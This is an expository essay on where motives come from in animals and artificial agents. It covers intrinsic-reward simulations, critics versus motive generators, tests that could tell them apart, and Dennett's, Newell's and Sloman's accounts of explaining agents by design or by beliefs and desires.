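Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulations to study how an agent's internal rewards relate to its fitness. They scored agents on a measure of fitness, which stood for reproductive success, and searched for the internal reward that led to the highest score. The agents learned only from their internal rewards and did not receive the fitness score as a signal.

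The agents used Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated return for each action in each state and corrects it after every step. Suppose an agent has given an action a value of 2. It takes the action, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state where the best action has a value of 3. If γ is 0.9, the return estimated from this step is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. If the agent moves its old estimate a tenth of the way towards the new one, the action's value rises from 2 to 2.17.

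In one simulation, the agents lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. An agent's fitness went up by 1 for each step at which it was not hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one led to the highest average fitness over lifetimes of 75,000 steps:

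| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Agents were hungry most of the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, the reward for being thirsty was slightly lower than for not being thirsty, by 0.04, even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Many reward functions led to more fitness than any that depended on hunger alone, and all of these better functions penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agents spent so much time avoiding thirst that they didn't eat often enough.

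An agent with unlimited time could have learned from the reward for eating that drinking makes it possible to eat. These agents had limited lives and learned slowly, so an immediate signal about thirst probably helped them.

In the other simulation, food was in two boxes. When an agent opened a box, it had to eat on the next step or the food escaped, and an open box closed again after a while. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did then could increase its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, so they could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents whose reward depended only on eating could only start learning then.

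Like Sloman's copying agent, the box-opening agents benefited later from what they did without representing that benefit. Opening boxes prepared them to find food. The simulations therefore support his suggestion that evolution could favour a mechanism because of what an animal learns from the behaviour it produces. They do not support his further claim that the mechanism could work without reward, since every agent learned from a reward signal. They also do not show that a critic works better than a motive generator. A programmer could compare the two by adding agents that form the motive "the box is open" whenever they see a closed box, and scoring them on the same measure of fitness.

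### Is an internal reward a motive generator?

Neither a critic nor a motive generator needs a further reason for what it does. The best critic penalised thirst because it was built that way, and the agent received no extra reward for having such a critic. Singh, Lewis and colleagues concluded in a longer article, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and that rewarding behaviours differ only in how directly they relate to evolutionary success. On this view, a reward for opening empty boxes is no more mysterious than a reward for eating.

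However, a generator gives the agent a description of an outcome, such as "the box is open", which a planner can look for ways to make true, while a critic gives it a number after something has happened. A Q-learning agent uses these numbers to assign values to its actions and doesn't have to represent an open box as something to bring about. If a motive is a specification of what to do or achieve, it isn't clear that this agent has a motive to open boxes, even though it opens them repeatedly.

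The answer also depends on how the rest of the agent uses the critic's output. If the agent forecasts that output and adopts the aim with the highest forecast, its motives are reward-based, and the critic is an alternative to a motive generator. If the output instead triggers new motives, the critic is part of a motive generator. For example, a critic might produce a high value whenever something surprising happens, and another mechanism might respond by adding the motive "find out what is behind the door" to the agent's store. A third design could form motives without any forecast and use rewards only to get better at achieving them.

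Barto describes the reinforcement-learning agent as the component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning, and warns against treating it as the whole animal or robot. He allows that innate mechanisms can also motivate animals by triggering fixed patterns of behaviour. So finding a critic in an animal's brain would show that some of its behaviour depends on reward, but other components could still produce motives without reward.

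### Curiosity with and without a score

Computational curiosity raises the same issue. In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed making machines curious by rewarding them for it. He concluded that there was "no need for devising a separate system". Barto explains that the learning process doesn't depend on where a reward signal comes from.

A designer can give an agent a motive to learn by rewarding it for improving its predictions. Suppose a robot's guesses about where a ball will stop are wrong by 40 centimetres at first, then 25, then 24. If the robot gets one point of reward for each centimetre of improvement, it would get 15 points and then 1. It would soon expect more reward from studying something else.

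A motive generator could also make the robot curious. When the ball stops in an unexpected place, the generator could add the motive "know what stopped the ball", and the planner could send the robot to look under the rug. The robot would drop the motive once it found out. It wouldn't compare how much it could learn under the rug with how much it could learn elsewhere.

The two robots are curious about different things. A person who receives an anonymous letter may want to know who sent it, and an equally informative fact about the history of envelopes would not satisfy her. A generator can produce a motive to find that particular answer. The robot that earns points for better predictions would accept any subject that earned as many points, unless its designer tied the reward to a particular question. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022)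 notes a related ambiguity in reinforcement learning, where "goal" can mean either maximising return or a particular accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon, and considers the first definition too limiting.

Schmidhuber's design shows that reward can produce curiosity without a separate system, but not that every curious agent works this way. Barto mentions other principles that could account for aspects of intrinsic motivation. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) argues that maximising external reward alone doesn't lead an agent to develop the general internal representations it needs for open-ended problems. Someone who builds curiosity from internal rewards could agree, because the objection is to relying on external reward.

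### Tests that separate the mechanisms

If critics and motive generators are different mechanisms, some experiments should be able to distinguish them. One is devaluation, which tests for habits by making an outcome unattractive after the animal has learned how to get it. Abel and Ho give the example of moving the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, researchers take this as evidence that it had represented a goal.

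Barto describes an experiment by Mollenauer in which hungry rats learned to run along an alley for food. When she tested some of them after they had eaten, they ran more slowly at once, without first having to find out that food was less enjoyable on a full stomach. A system that stored only how much reward running had brought in the past would not have changed so quickly. But hunger may also make rats run faster whatever they are running towards.

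A motive that depends on expected reward should disappear when the agent learns that the outcome no longer brings any. But habits survive this devaluation, so survival alone doesn't show that a motive is architecture-based. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the stored value of pressing is 5. The experimenter then gives the rat the same food in another cage and makes the rat ill. Because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since, the stored value is still 5, and the rat presses again when it gets the chance. A rat that plans wouldn't press, because it would work out that pressing leads to food it no longer wants. The experimenter should test both rats without delivering any food, because otherwise the habitual rat could learn during the test that pressing is no longer rewarding.

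A habit therefore persists because of rewards in the past, and persistence alone can't distinguish it from a motive that never depended on reward. Changing the route can. A habit links a situation to an action, so it offers no alternative when that action stops working. A motive specifies an outcome, and a planner can look for another way to reach it. The table gives the results to expect from each mechanism in its simplest form:

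| Mechanism | The outcome loses its value | Someone switches off the critic | Something blocks the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | The behaviour continues until new experience weakens it | The behaviour continues, and fades only if the agent is still learning | The agent repeats the old action or gives up |
| Planner that maximises expected reward | The behaviour stops once the agent knows | The behaviour stops once the agent no longer forecasts a reward | The agent finds another route if the outcome still promises enough |
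| Motive generator and planner | The behaviour continues | The behaviour continues | The agent finds another route |

Only the motive generator with a planner is expected to keep pursuing a devalued outcome in new ways. Continuing to pursue the outcome in new ways would be much better evidence for architecture-based motivation than persistence alone.

An engineer could run all these tests on a robot, but in an animal it is hard to switch off the critic without damaging something else. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped feeding themselves, but that may be because they could no longer turn any motive into action. An animal that kept pursuing an outcome after losing its reward signals would be more informative.

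A negative result can also mislead, because devaluation may lead an agent to drop a motive that reward did not help produce. If the agent is a robot, its engineer could check whether the motive still appeared in the store.

A positive result can mislead if the experimenter has devalued the wrong reward. A robot that keeps rolling a ball after it stops getting points for doing so may have a critic that rewards the sight of a rolling ball. To check whether the robot is still maximising reward, the experimenter could vary the odds of success. Suppose the robot would get 5 points for rolling the ball, with a 40% chance of success, and 3 points for closing a drawer, with a 90% chance. The expected rewards are 2 and 2.7, so a reward maximiser would choose the drawer. If the chance of success with the ball rose to 60%, its expected reward would be 3, and a reward maximiser would switch to the ball.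 A copying robot that deals with its desires in order of arrival would ignore the odds. But a robot could also use the odds to choose among motives that arose without reward, so switching wouldn't show that its motives came from reward.

The woman who washes her hands forty times a day shows how the tests could work together. If she still turns on the tap after washing has stopped relieving her anxiety, this may be a habit. But if the tap is broken and she walks to a neighbour's house to wash, or opens a bottle of mineral water, that habit doesn't explain what she does. She may still be hoping for relief, so a psychologist would need to ask what she expects, ideally beforehand. If she says she expects none and washes anyway, the hedonist has to appeal to an expectation she doesn't know she has.

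## How does explaining by design differ from explaining by beliefs and desires?

The hedonist says that the hand-washing woman expects relief without knowing it. He infers this by assuming that her behaviour makes sense and working out what she would have to want and believe. A psychologist who suspects that touching a door handle triggers a motive generator explains the same behaviour by how the woman's mind works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named these two kinds of explanation and described when each is useful.

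### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered a person who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. She could use any of three strategies, which he called stances:

- **Physical stance:** She starts from the machine's physical state and applies the laws of nature, following the electrical signals until the machine displays a move. This would work in principle, but there are far too many signals for anyone to follow.
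- **Design stance:** She studies the program and works out which move it will produce, assuming that nothing breaks down. She can ignore the wiring, because another machine running the same program would make the same move.
- **Intentional stance:** She treats the computer as a rational opponent that knows the position and wants to win, and predicts that it will make the best move it can.

If someone playing chess against a program carelessly leaves her queen where a pawn can take it, she can use the intentional stance to predict at once that the program will take it. Predicting this from the design stance requires much more work. If the program examines every sequence of three moves, and each turn offers about 30 legal moves, she would have to examine about 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 sequences, as the program does.

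The design stance is better for predicting mistakes. Suppose a chess program can take a pawn, but will lose a rook five moves later if it does. A rational player would leave the pawn alone. This program searches only three moves ahead, so it will take the pawn, and an opponent who knows its design can set the trap.

In 1987 Dennett wrote out the intentional stance as a recipe, which Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, quote in their analysis of his work:

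1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

For example, a man is running towards a bus stop as a bus pulls in. He can see the bus, so he ought to believe that it will leave soon. People who run for buses usually have somewhere to be, so he ought to want to catch it. We can predict that he will wave if the doors start to close.

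The recipe depends heavily on the word "ought". In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) quotes Dennett's rough principles for applying it. An agent's beliefs are those it ought to have, given its senses, its needs for information and its history, so they are mostly true and relevant to its life. Its desires are those it ought to have, given its biological needs and the most practicable ways to meet them. An evolved agent will therefore want to survive and reproduce, and to have food, security, health and whatever else seems likely to help. Its actions are those that would be rational given these beliefs and desires.

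Dennett calls something an "intentional system" if treating it as rational is a useful way to predict it, whatever is inside it. The chess computer can therefore qualify without really having beliefs. If these predictions fail, an observer can fall back on the design stance, or on the physical stance if a part has broken.

### The boy who gave the wrong change

In an essay from the early 1980s, the philosopher Stephen Stich's main objection to Dennett is that people are often irrational, and that we have no difficulty describing their irrationality in terms of beliefs and desires. For example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change. She assumes that he isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat.

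In another of his examples, an astronaut sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for the gravity of an asteroid he knew was nearby. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its other beliefs, so it could not make this mistake. If we used "belief" only for the states of ideally rational agents, we could not explain the astronaut's mistake.

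Desires raise a similar problem. Brown collects spiders, though he doesn't find them pretty and they are worth nothing. He dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a species he lacks. Stich doesn't consider Brown irrational, but he finds it implausible that Brown ought to want the spider. An agent with only the desires it ought to have would not want it.

Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings, which he calls the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, an observer whose prediction fails should first check whether the person lacked some information or had an unexpected goal. Perhaps the person didn't hear, or doesn't know English. If the failures continue, the observer should give up the intentional stance and use a kind of design stance. Dennett held that intentional explanation cannot, in principle, predict lapses. A chess player may predict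 that her opponent will forget about her knight once she moves her queen, but if psychologists rigorously supported such a prediction, it would become a prediction from the design or physical stance.

Dennett also suggested that evolution would make animals mostly rational. Stich replied that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after eating one kind of berry may be better off treating every similar berry as poisonous, even if most of them are harmless.

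According to the soft line, people start with the ideal of rationality and correct it with what they have learned about human weaknesses. Dennett accepted that everyone uses such knowledge, but insisted that people add it to a framework of rational norms. Earlier he had worried that building a fixed amount of error into the theory of belief would be like changing the rules of chess to allow a certain number of illegal moves in a game.

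Stich prefers the soft line but would drop the norms. He thinks we understand others by comparing them with ourselves. The boy doesn't puzzle us because we have all made mistakes in arithmetic, but we struggle to describe the beliefs of someone whose reasoning is nothing like ours.

The lemonade stand example damages Dennett's view less than it seems to. If the customer points out the mistake, she expects the boy to be surprised and hand over two cents. A rational person would respond this way if he believed he had given the right change and wanted to be honest. The customer needs to know about the boy's arithmetic to explain one error, but she can predict nearly everything else he does by treating him as rational.

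Brown's desire for spiders is a harder case, because it isn't a lapse in reasoning. Once we know that he wants the spider, the fourth step of the recipe correctly predicts that he will pack a jar, book a room near the desert and get up early. But the third step fails, because nobody could have worked out from his needs that he would want spiders. Stich doubts that anyone knows what a general theory of the desires an agent ought to have would imply, and asks whether a frog should want as many offspring as possible. An agent with architecture-based motives is likely to have many desires like Brown's.

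### Newell's knowledge level

The AI researcher Allen Newell reached a similar idea through computer science. Engineers can describe the same computer at several levels, such as its circuits, logic and program. Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed another level above the program, at which an agent has only a body, knowledge and goals. A single law, the principle of rationality, connects them: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

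"Selects" here means that the action becomes a candidate. If several actions lead to the same goal, they are all candidates. If the agent has two goals, it prefers an action that achieves both, which Newell expressed as the intersection of two sets. Suppose a robot wants to make a ball roll and also wants the broom out of the cupboard. It could roll the ball with a stick or with the broom, and it could get the broom out by using it or by leaning it against the wall. Then

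{use the stick, use the broom} ∩ {use the broom, lean the broom on the wall} = {use the broom},

and we can predict that the robot will use the broom. But if it wants to roll the ball and also to recharge its battery, no action may do both, and the intersection is empty. Newell allowed for extra rules about preferences and risk, but held that no set of such rules could determine every action.

Newell illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady or the Tiger?* A princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival whom her lover would have to marry. He opens the door she signals, but the story ends without revealing what was behind it. Even someone who knew everything the princess knew and wanted might be unable to work out which door she chose. Newell called this the "radical incompleteness" of the knowledge level, because whole ranges of behaviour may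 make sense only to someone who looks at the program.

Newell thought that he and Dennett were trying to characterise the same class of systems and that rationality was equally central for both, but they disagreed about what a level is. Dennett's stances are ways for an observer to treat a system. Newell held that computer levels exist as much as anything does, so his claim about the knowledge level could turn out to be false.

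An observer can use Newell's principle to infer an agent's actions from its goals, but she has to know the goals first. The principle doesn't explain why the robot acquired the goal of rolling the ball this morning.

### Sloman's information level

Sloman objected to Dennett's and Newell's ideas because both require beliefs and desires to explain actions as if the agent were rational, a restriction he thought unnecessary. In 1994 he held that we should look for rationality in an agent's design, not in its behaviour. Two chess programs might make the same brilliant move, one by analysing the position and the other by finding it in a list of famous games, so an observer can't tell from the move alone which program reasoned its way to it.

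In his 1996 paper, Sloman proposed exploring designs that vary in how rational they are and judging them from different standpoints. He noted that genes may survive only if the agents carrying them sometimes act in ways that are irrational from the agents' own viewpoint. For example, a bird that leads a fox away from its nest takes a risk that makes little sense if it only wants to stay alive. If we assume the bird is rational, we have to explain the risk by crediting it with a further desire, such as to save its young. If we study its design instead, we might find a mechanism that makes it flutter along the ground whenever a fox comes close.

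Sloman wanted to keep the words "belief" and "desire" but use them at what he called the information level, which describes what information an agent has, which mechanisms acquire, store and change it, and what they use it for. At this level, the copying robot has a desire to make the ball roll because the description "the ball rolls" is in a store that the intention-former reads. If the same description were in the other store, it would be a belief. Describing an agent this way is a kind of design stance, but it leaves out the hardware, so the same account would be equally true of a robot with different chips.

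At the information level, an agent can have contradictory beliefs, because no mechanism is guaranteed to compare them. It can also fail to use what it knows. The astronaut had the information that there was an asteroid outside the window, but that information didn't reach the process that calculated the setting. We can say this and still describe him as having beliefs, without treating him as ideally rational.

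John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence, wanted to extend the design stance in the same direction. Dennett's usual example of that stance is a traveller who sets a motel alarm clock without knowing whether it contains a quartz crystal or a balance wheel. McCarthy's short draft *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990) applied the idea to minds. His approach was to decide which mental states would be useful for a task, and then work out how a machine could realise them as data structures.

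McCarthy's example is a surgeon who says "scalpel" to a nurse. The nurse already knows what is going on and is only unsure which instrument the surgeon needs and when, and one word is enough to resolve that uncertainty. McCarthy didn't regard the word as an abbreviation of a longer sentence. To explain why the word works, we have to describe what the surgeon and the nurse both know.

McCarthy gave three arguments for describing mental states that nobody can yet observe. Biologists have made unexpected advances whenever they managed to look inside a system they had treated as a black box. A computer program would be very hard to explain only by listing which inputs lead to which outputs. And programmers who make programs communicate rely on the states of the programs' memories. He admitted that describing hidden states increases the chance of mistakes. His arguments support looking for some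 internal states, but not any particular set of them. The simplest set he considered is a list of sentences that the agent believes, which he thought was generally too simple. The copying robot has such a list and a second one for its desires.

### Does a desire have to be somewhere inside?

Dennett argued that a desire need not correspond to anything in particular inside the agent. He imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's. Sally uses a quite different program to produce the same actions, though her delays and errors may differ. Someone who predicts that Mary will go to the bank because she wants money can make the same prediction about both robots. Dennett compared beliefs and desires to abstract aids to calculation, and thought it unlikely that people have separate stores of them.

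A practical advantage of Dennett's view is that we could still say people want things even if psychologists discovered that no two people's minds run the same program, or that nobody has a store of desires. He hoped this would protect our idea of ourselves as responsible agents from most surprises in brain science. Sloman's information level offers less protection, because learning how someone's mind works could show that she lacks a desire we thought she had.

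Stich objected that the protection goes too far. Dennett himself conceded that we would change our minds about people who turned out to be puppets that Martians control remotely, so it seems to matter to us where the behaviour comes from. But if having beliefs only meant being predictable from the intentional stance, the discovery should make no difference, because the puppets would be as predictable as before.

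The disagreement is partly about how to use a word, but it affects what counts as a motive. A robot like Sally might fetch a stick and push the ball without containing any description of a rolling ball. Dennett could say she wants the ball to roll, but on Sloman's account she would not have that motive, because a motive is a specification that the agent contains and uses.

### The copying robot explained both ways

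Suppose an observer sees the copying robot take a stick and reach under a chair, but knows nothing about its program. From the intentional stance, she concludes that the robot wants the ball to roll and believes that the stick is long enough. She can then correctly predict that it will try a broom if someone takes away the stick, and that it will stop if the ball rolls by itself.

She would have done less well if she had started before the child rolled the ball. The third step of the recipe would then have led her to ask what a household robot ought to want. Its purpose is presumably to help in the house, so she would have expected it to pick the ball up and put it away. She can say the robot wants to roll the ball only after it has started acting on that desire.

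An engineer who knows the design can explain why the desire arose and why it arose then. The child rolled the ball, the generator's trigger condition was met soon afterwards, and the generator copied that event. The engineer also knows that the generator doesn't check whether an event is worth repeating, so she can predict that the robot will form motives to do useless and harmful things, even if it never has before.

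For example, suppose the people in a kitchen do 50 things an hour, of which 38 are useful, 10 are pointless and 2 are harmful, such as dropping a plate. If the generator copies 10 of these events at random each hour, the robot will form an average of 10 × 2/50 = 0.4 harmful motives an hour, or two every five hours, and about two pointless ones an hour. An observer who assumed that the robot wanted only what it ought to want would predict no harmful or pointless motives.

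A defender of the intentional stance could say that the observer chose the wrong desire. If she credited the robot with a general desire to do what people do, she would expect it to drop plates too, and many of her predictions would be as accurate as the engineer's. But a rational agent with that desire would look for events to copy and try not to miss any, and the robot does neither. She would also have to learn about the desire by watching the robot, whereas the engineer could predict what it would do on its first day.

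Here is how the two kinds of explanation compare:

| What someone wants to predict | Intentional stance | Design stance | Knowledge that the better prediction requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the robot will get past the chair | It will use anything it believes will reach the ball | The same answer, after much more work | Its current desire and roughly what it believes |
| What it will want next | Something useful, which is often wrong | A copy of something that has just happened | The generator's trigger and recent events |
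| Whether it will try to drop a plate | No, unless it has copied harmful events before | Yes, if it copies that event | That the generator ignores consequences |
| What happens if a fault stops the generator from changing the times of events | No clear prediction | The robot will form desires that are already satisfied, and do nothing | How the generator edits what it copies |

An observer can also combine the stances. The engineer might use the design to predict that the robot will soon want a cup to fall off the table, then assume the robot is rational to predict how it will make the cup fall. That way she doesn't have to trace the planner's search, which may cover thousands of sequences. This works only because the planner is good at finding ways to satisfy the robot's desires. If the planner were bad, she would need the design stance for both predictions.

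### Dennett's "Real Patterns"

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett used John Conway's Game of Life to answer the objection that the intentional stance is just a trick we use until we know better. The game takes place on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. These rules determine everything that happens in the game.

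One arrangement of five squares, called a glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. Suppose a glider is alone on a grid of 200 by 200 squares. A computer that applied the rules to every square would need 40,000 × 400 = 16 million updates to find where the glider will be after 400 steps. Someone who knows about gliders can divide 400 by 4 to find that it will have moved 100 squares along the diagonal. If another object is in the way, this shortcut may fail, and she will have to go back to applying the rules to each square.

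Dennett thought that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail. The description can have exceptions, and the pattern exists even if nobody has noticed it. He held that beliefs and desires are real in this way. If a friend promises to meet you at the station at six, you can predict where she will be without knowing anything about her brain cells. A physicist who ignored her promise would need an enormous calculation to match your prediction.

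This partly answers Newell's complaint that Dennett left the levels up to the observer. Although the observer chooses which stance to take, she doesn't decide whether it saves her any work. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns of belief and desire in the same person, each with its own errors, and that there may be no further fact that settles which observer was right.

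The pattern that an observer describes as "it wants the ball to roll" is therefore real in the copying robot, and she found it with far less work than the engineer would have needed to read the program. But she would find much the same pattern in a robot that rolled balls because it expected points for doing so. "Real Patterns" gives her good reason to say that both robots want the ball to roll, but no reason to say that their desires arose in the same way, and the origin of such desires is what Sloman and the defenders of reward disagree about.

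Often nobody knows an agent's design, as with a stranger or a crow, and then the intentional stance may be all we have. Even complete access to the design may not help. Sloman mentions experimenters who evolved neural networks to control robots and sometimes got networks that worked but seemed impossible to understand. He thought such systems might still have higher-level descriptions that researchers could discover if they developed the right concepts. Until they do, the design stance is of little practical use for these robots, although their behaviour depends on their design as much as any other robot's.

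### Does a design need a designer?

If every design implied a designer with intentions, explaining a robot's desire by its design would just replace the robot's desire with the designer's. Vermaas and colleagues found that Dennett was unclear about whether design implies such a designer. He argued that a designer's intentions are irrelevant to what a thing is for, since someone can buy an old iron and use it as a doorstop. But he also described the design stance towards a chess computer as using knowledge of how the computer was designed, and he often wrote about evolution as "Mother Nature", who has reasons for her designs.

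Other philosophers have resolved the ambiguity in opposite ways. Matthew Ratcliffe argued that we can't think of nature as designed unless we first take the intentional stance towards a designer. Ruth Millikan held that the intentional stance depends on the design stance, because we would be foolish to expect an animal that had become rational by accident to stay rational. We therefore need to know that it has a design for being rational. Lynne Rudder Baker thought that the design stance tends to reduce to either the intentional or the physical stance, because we can't say that something has malfunctioned without either referring to someone's intentions or describing a purely physical fact.

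Vermaas and colleagues recommend replacing Dennett's design stance with two stances. In the teleological design stance, an observer assigns functions to a thing's parts based on her own purposes or values. In the intentional designer stance, she assumes that the functions come from a rational designer. Engineers use both. They normally describe a part by what its designer intended it to do, but after a gas explosion they may report that a light switch functioned as a detonator, without suggesting that anyone designed it to be one.

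Archaeologists sometimes need to consider the makers' intentions too. Some Babylonian vessels contain copper and iron and could have worked as batteries, so someone who considered only what they were best suited for might conclude that people used them to produce electricity. On a rival view, the vessels held sacred scrolls, and their makers believed these metals would protect the scrolls from divine terror.

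The explanation of the copying robot's desires doesn't depend on who is right. The robot wants the ball to roll because its generator copied an event, whatever the generator's history. Purposes matter when someone judges whether the generator is working properly. If it produces a motive to drop a plate, the robot's owner may call this a malfunction, even though every part is doing what it did when the robot copied something useful. To predict the next such motive, an engineer needs to know what the generator does, whether or not anyone intended it.

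### Unopened boxes in psychology

Psychologists also explain behaviour by describing what people want, and Murayama and Jach think they too often stop there. One example is the need for competence, a supposed basic motivation to master one's surroundings. Deci and his colleague Richard Ryan developed the concept from White's work. Many psychologists would say people explore, and stay interested in a subject for years, because they have this need. Murayama and Jach compare such a need to a black box. It appears to generate the behaviour, but nobody has described how, and because the explanation seems complete, researchers may stop looking for the mechanism.

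They don't regard such explanations as circular or useless. Someone who assumes that people need competence can predict that they will seek out feedback or try difficult puzzles, even if she has only seen them explore. Dennett claimed the same advantage for the intentional stance, that it predicts a lot from few assumptions. But a need that makes people act is like a little person inside them who wants things, and the little person's actions have to be explained too.

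To show how underlying processes could explain motivated behaviour, Murayama and Jach describe an agent that seeks information in several steps. It notices a gap in its knowledge and estimates how rewarding filling it would be. If the estimate is high enough, it looks for the information. Finding it is rewarding, so the agent values that sort of information more in future. The new knowledge also makes the agent aware of further gaps, and the process starts again.

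An observer would say that this agent wants to master its surroundings, but no part of it represents a need for competence. Explaining its behavior by such a need would also treat exploration and lasting interest as one thing, while in the model they have different causes. The agent explores because it expects information to be rewarding, and it stays interested for a long time because each answer reveals new gaps.

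This agent's motives are based on forecasts of reward, so the model isn't evidence for Sloman's view. Murayama and Jach say they chose the model only as an illustration and that reward learning isn't the only way to specify such processes. A motive generator can also make an agent curious, and the observer might again explain its behaviour by a need for competence. Psychologists who explain behaviour by such needs therefore haven't yet committed themselves to either Sloman's view or his opponents'.

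Murayama and Jach also admit that their model doesn't get rid of motivation, because it assumes that the agent will seek rewarding information. Researchers could ask whether novelty, for example, makes information rewarding, and would arrive at narrower and narrower motives until the word "motive" no longer seemed useful. Few people would say that someone who turns to look at a sudden movement had a motive to turn. Citing Dennett and Newell, Murayama and Jach accept that explanations at different levels serve different purposes and that none should replace the others.

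Several psychologists replied to Murayama and Jach in the same journal. Rex Wright and two colleagues thought that some older theories had already described the processes behind motivation. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, for example, describes the processes that lead people to change their beliefs and doesn't assume a need for consistency. Franz Wurm and two colleagues agreed that computational models are essential but warned that a plausible model may not describe how the brain works. Many brain-imaging studies seemed to show that certain regions compute the value of each option, as many reinforcement-learning models do. More recent work suggests that a different kind of algorithm, which adjusts the agent's way of acting more directly, fits the evidence better. So if a model explores as people do, its design could produce the behaviour, but psychologists still have to find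 out whether people have that design.

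## How can one tell which kind of explanation fits an artificial agent?

Engineers can copy an artificial agent, rerun it and change its parts, so it should be easier to find out how a robot works than how a person does. But asking whether to explain a robot by its design or by its beliefs and desires can mean asking which explanation people use when they watch it, or which one its behaviour and inner workings support. Someone who says her robot vacuum cleaner wants to go to the kitchen shows how she thinks about the machine, but she may be wrong about why it turned towards the kitchen.

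### How people describe a robot

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, asked 106 Italian speakers to explain the behaviour of iCub, a humanoid robot. Their questionnaire had 34 scenarios, each with three photographs and two descriptions. In one, iCub plays cards with a person who looks away. The robot leans towards the person's cards and then returns to its original position. The two descriptions were that iCub was trying to cheat and that it had lost its balance for a moment, and participants moved a slider towards the one they found more plausible.

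On a scale from 0 (a completely mechanical description) to 100 (a completely mental one), the overall average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side. Averages for single scenarios ran from 10.07 to 78.16, although the robot was the same throughout, so the scores depended heavily on what people saw it doing. Of the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 (69.7%) averaged below 50 and 27 (30.3%) averaged above it. Individual answers tended to lie near the ends of the scale, so someone who averaged 50 had probably chosen mental descriptions for some scenarios and mechanical ones for others, rather than answering near the middle each time.

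These results support Marchesi and colleagues' modest conclusion that people sometimes prefer a mental description of a robot. They don't show how a robot compares with a person. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human actor, but participants found it very strange because nobody normally explains a person's actions by the calibration of motors. The scores also depend on the wording. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences from 0 (mechanical) to 10 (mental) without seeing any pictures. The sentences meant to be mechanical averaged 4.3, and the researchers rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs.

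Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) followed the questionnaire with two further studies, reported in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, in which a task of this kind had a reliable structure. A reliable test can still measure something other than what its name suggests. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* warns that people who judge pictures or written scenes are thinking about a behaviour rather than reacting to it directly. Some experimenters have therefore studied direct reactions. Wiese and colleagues found in 2012 that a robot's gaze steered people's attention more strongly when they had reason to think a human was controlling the robot. Marchesi and three colleagues reported in 2025 that adopting the intentional stance affects people's social attention when they interact with a humanoid robot.

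### Attributing a mind without attributing rationality

Datteri (2026) objects in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that such studies cover only half of the intentional stance. They measure whether people credit a robot with beliefs and desires, but barely examine whether people also assume it will act rationally on them.

The difference matters when people have to predict what a machine will do. A pedestrian who thinks a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting her will step into the road only if she also thinks the car will act rationally on that desire. If she believes that only humans are rational, she may stay on the pavement.

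People can attribute mental states to a machine without attributing rationality to it, and vice versa. For example, an observer might use a rule to predict what her vacuum cleaner will do, such as "If it wants to recharge and believes the charger is in a certain room, it turns towards that room." She can use this rule without asking whether turning that way is sensible. She could just as easily use a rule that it always turns away from the charger when it has that desire and belief, because neither rule assumes that the machine is rational.

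A system can also be rational without having mental states. Datteri's example is the psychologist John Anderson's "rational analysis", in which one works out the best behaviour for a system from its goal, its environment and the limits on its computing power. An engineer could use this method to work out when a thermostat should switch on a slow heater to keep a room near 20 degrees. She could then expect a well-made thermostat to do that, without supposing that it wants anything.

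Datteri suggests that ordinary people may often think of robots as having beliefs and desires that interact mechanically, which he calls a kind of "mentalistic design stance". An engineer who describes the copying robot at Sloman's information level thinks of it this way. If she had to choose between a mental and a mechanical explanation, no position on the questionnaire's slider would fit her view well. Datteri also doubts that the questionnaire's mechanical descriptions are free of references to mental states. In one of them, iCub tracks a girl's hand movements, which presumably requires an internal representation of where the hand is.

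He points to a 1995 experiment by Gergely and colleagues with 12-month-old infants as a possible model for a better test. One group repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path around an obstacle. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, these infants were more surprised when the ball took the same curved path than when it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest available route.

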